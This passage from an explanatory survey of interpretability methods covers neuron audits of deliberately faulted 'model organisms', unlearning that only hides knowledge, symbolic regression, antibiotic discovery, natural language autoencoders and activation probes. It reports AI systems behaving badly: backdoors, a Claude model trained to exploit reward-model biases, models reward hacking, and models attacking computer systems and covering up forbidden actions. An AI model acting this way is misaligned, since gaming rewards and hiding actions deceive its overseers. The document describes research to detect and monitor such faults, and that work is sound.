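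The audit came closest to a test with known answers. Researchers build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, so that others can practise finding it. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds:

- models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger;
- models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad behaviour in general;
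- models that had learned subliminally, by training on another model's apparently unrelated output and picking up one of its traits.

They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. Training had largely reused the neurons' existing functions, so descriptions written for the original model could still help interpret the altered one. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights. However, these behaviours had been planted, and the auditor could compare the model with an unaltered version, which outsiders often don't have for a commercial model.

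Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, by a mechanism similar to a backdoor. Hidden knowledge may be recoverable, which matters to anyone who releases model weights. Others can test the claim by trying to recover the facts.

This evidence supports chosen examples more than generated ones. The most direct confirmations for images generated by activation maximization are still smaller. Flovik changed a prediction by strengthening a golf-ball feature, and Shinkle and Lescroart made pictures for regions of the brain and tested them in a scanner.

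### Equations and rules on new data

Confirmed cases are rarer for symbolic explanations. The dark matter formula of Cranmer and colleagues held on the densest clumps, which were a harder test but came from the same simulation as the others. No one had compared the formula with astronomical observations.

In 2022, Lemos and others tested this approach on real observations by training a graph network on 30 years of data about the motion of the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Symbolic regression on the trained network gave Newton's law of gravitation, one of the most thoroughly confirmed equations, and the network had also inferred the masses of the bodies. The researchers had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network, which probably explains why the result was much cleaner than for the transformers that Vafa and others trained on planetary motion. The success confirms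 the method, but the law was already known.

In medicine, an explanation has helped to find new antibiotic candidates. Wong and others (2023) measured how 39,312 compounds affect the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, and trained graph networks to predict both effects. They then applied the networks to about 12 million more compounds. For the promising ones, they searched for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that is enough by itself for the network to predict antibiotic activity. A rationale works like a simple rule that a molecule containing this part can be expected to be active.

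The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the ones that worked came disproportionately from the families the rationales had defined. One family also reduced infections in mice with MRSA, a bacterial strain resistant to common antibiotics. These tests were independent of the network, although its predictions had already narrowed the choice of compounds. The results are stronger evidence that the rule is correct as chemistry than that it accurately describes the network.

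The confirmed findings about networks themselves are modest. In one case, Weiss and colleagues found a real fault in a small network, which accepted an invalid email address.

### Written descriptions and activation monitors

By late 2026, newer tools are used alongside the three families for the same practical purposes. The main ones are the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to turn activations into text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they were developed because tools such as sparse autoencoders, though informative, produce complex output that people still have to interpret.

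Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries of the text so far, then train with a reward for close reconstruction. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text that still allowed increasingly accurate reconstruction.

One of their findings was confirmed unusually clearly. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. As with the copyright tag, an explanation had helped reveal a fault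 in the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. AI agents had to discover this motive. With the written descriptions, they could find it even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not what linked them. The descriptions did not help agents find significantly more of the habits, and when agents could search the part of the training data that described the biases, a plain search was enough. Descriptions from a pair trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models at all. Since the descriptions also contain false details, the researchers use them to form hypotheses, trust recurring themes more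 than single claims, and check the findings by other methods.

Monitoring has to run all the time, so it needs a method that takes less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models' activations carry a clear signal when the models cheat on a task to earn a reward, and that probes can detect this signal in real time. Such a probe detects only the one behavior chosen in advance.

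Demand for such tools is growing, for reasons Lindsey gave in Anthropic's statement of priorities of December 3, 2026. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led them to do so. The team therefore gives priority to monitoring activations and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause, work it expects to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

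The older methods are still used, partly as components of the new ones. When an agent chooses neurons for an audit, it considers, among other evidence, the passages that activate each neuron most. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version of the J-lens, called the J++ lens, which uses relevance propagation instead of the ordinary backward pass to compute its table of gradients. The new lens also sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Extracted rules and programs seem to be little used in such investigations so far.
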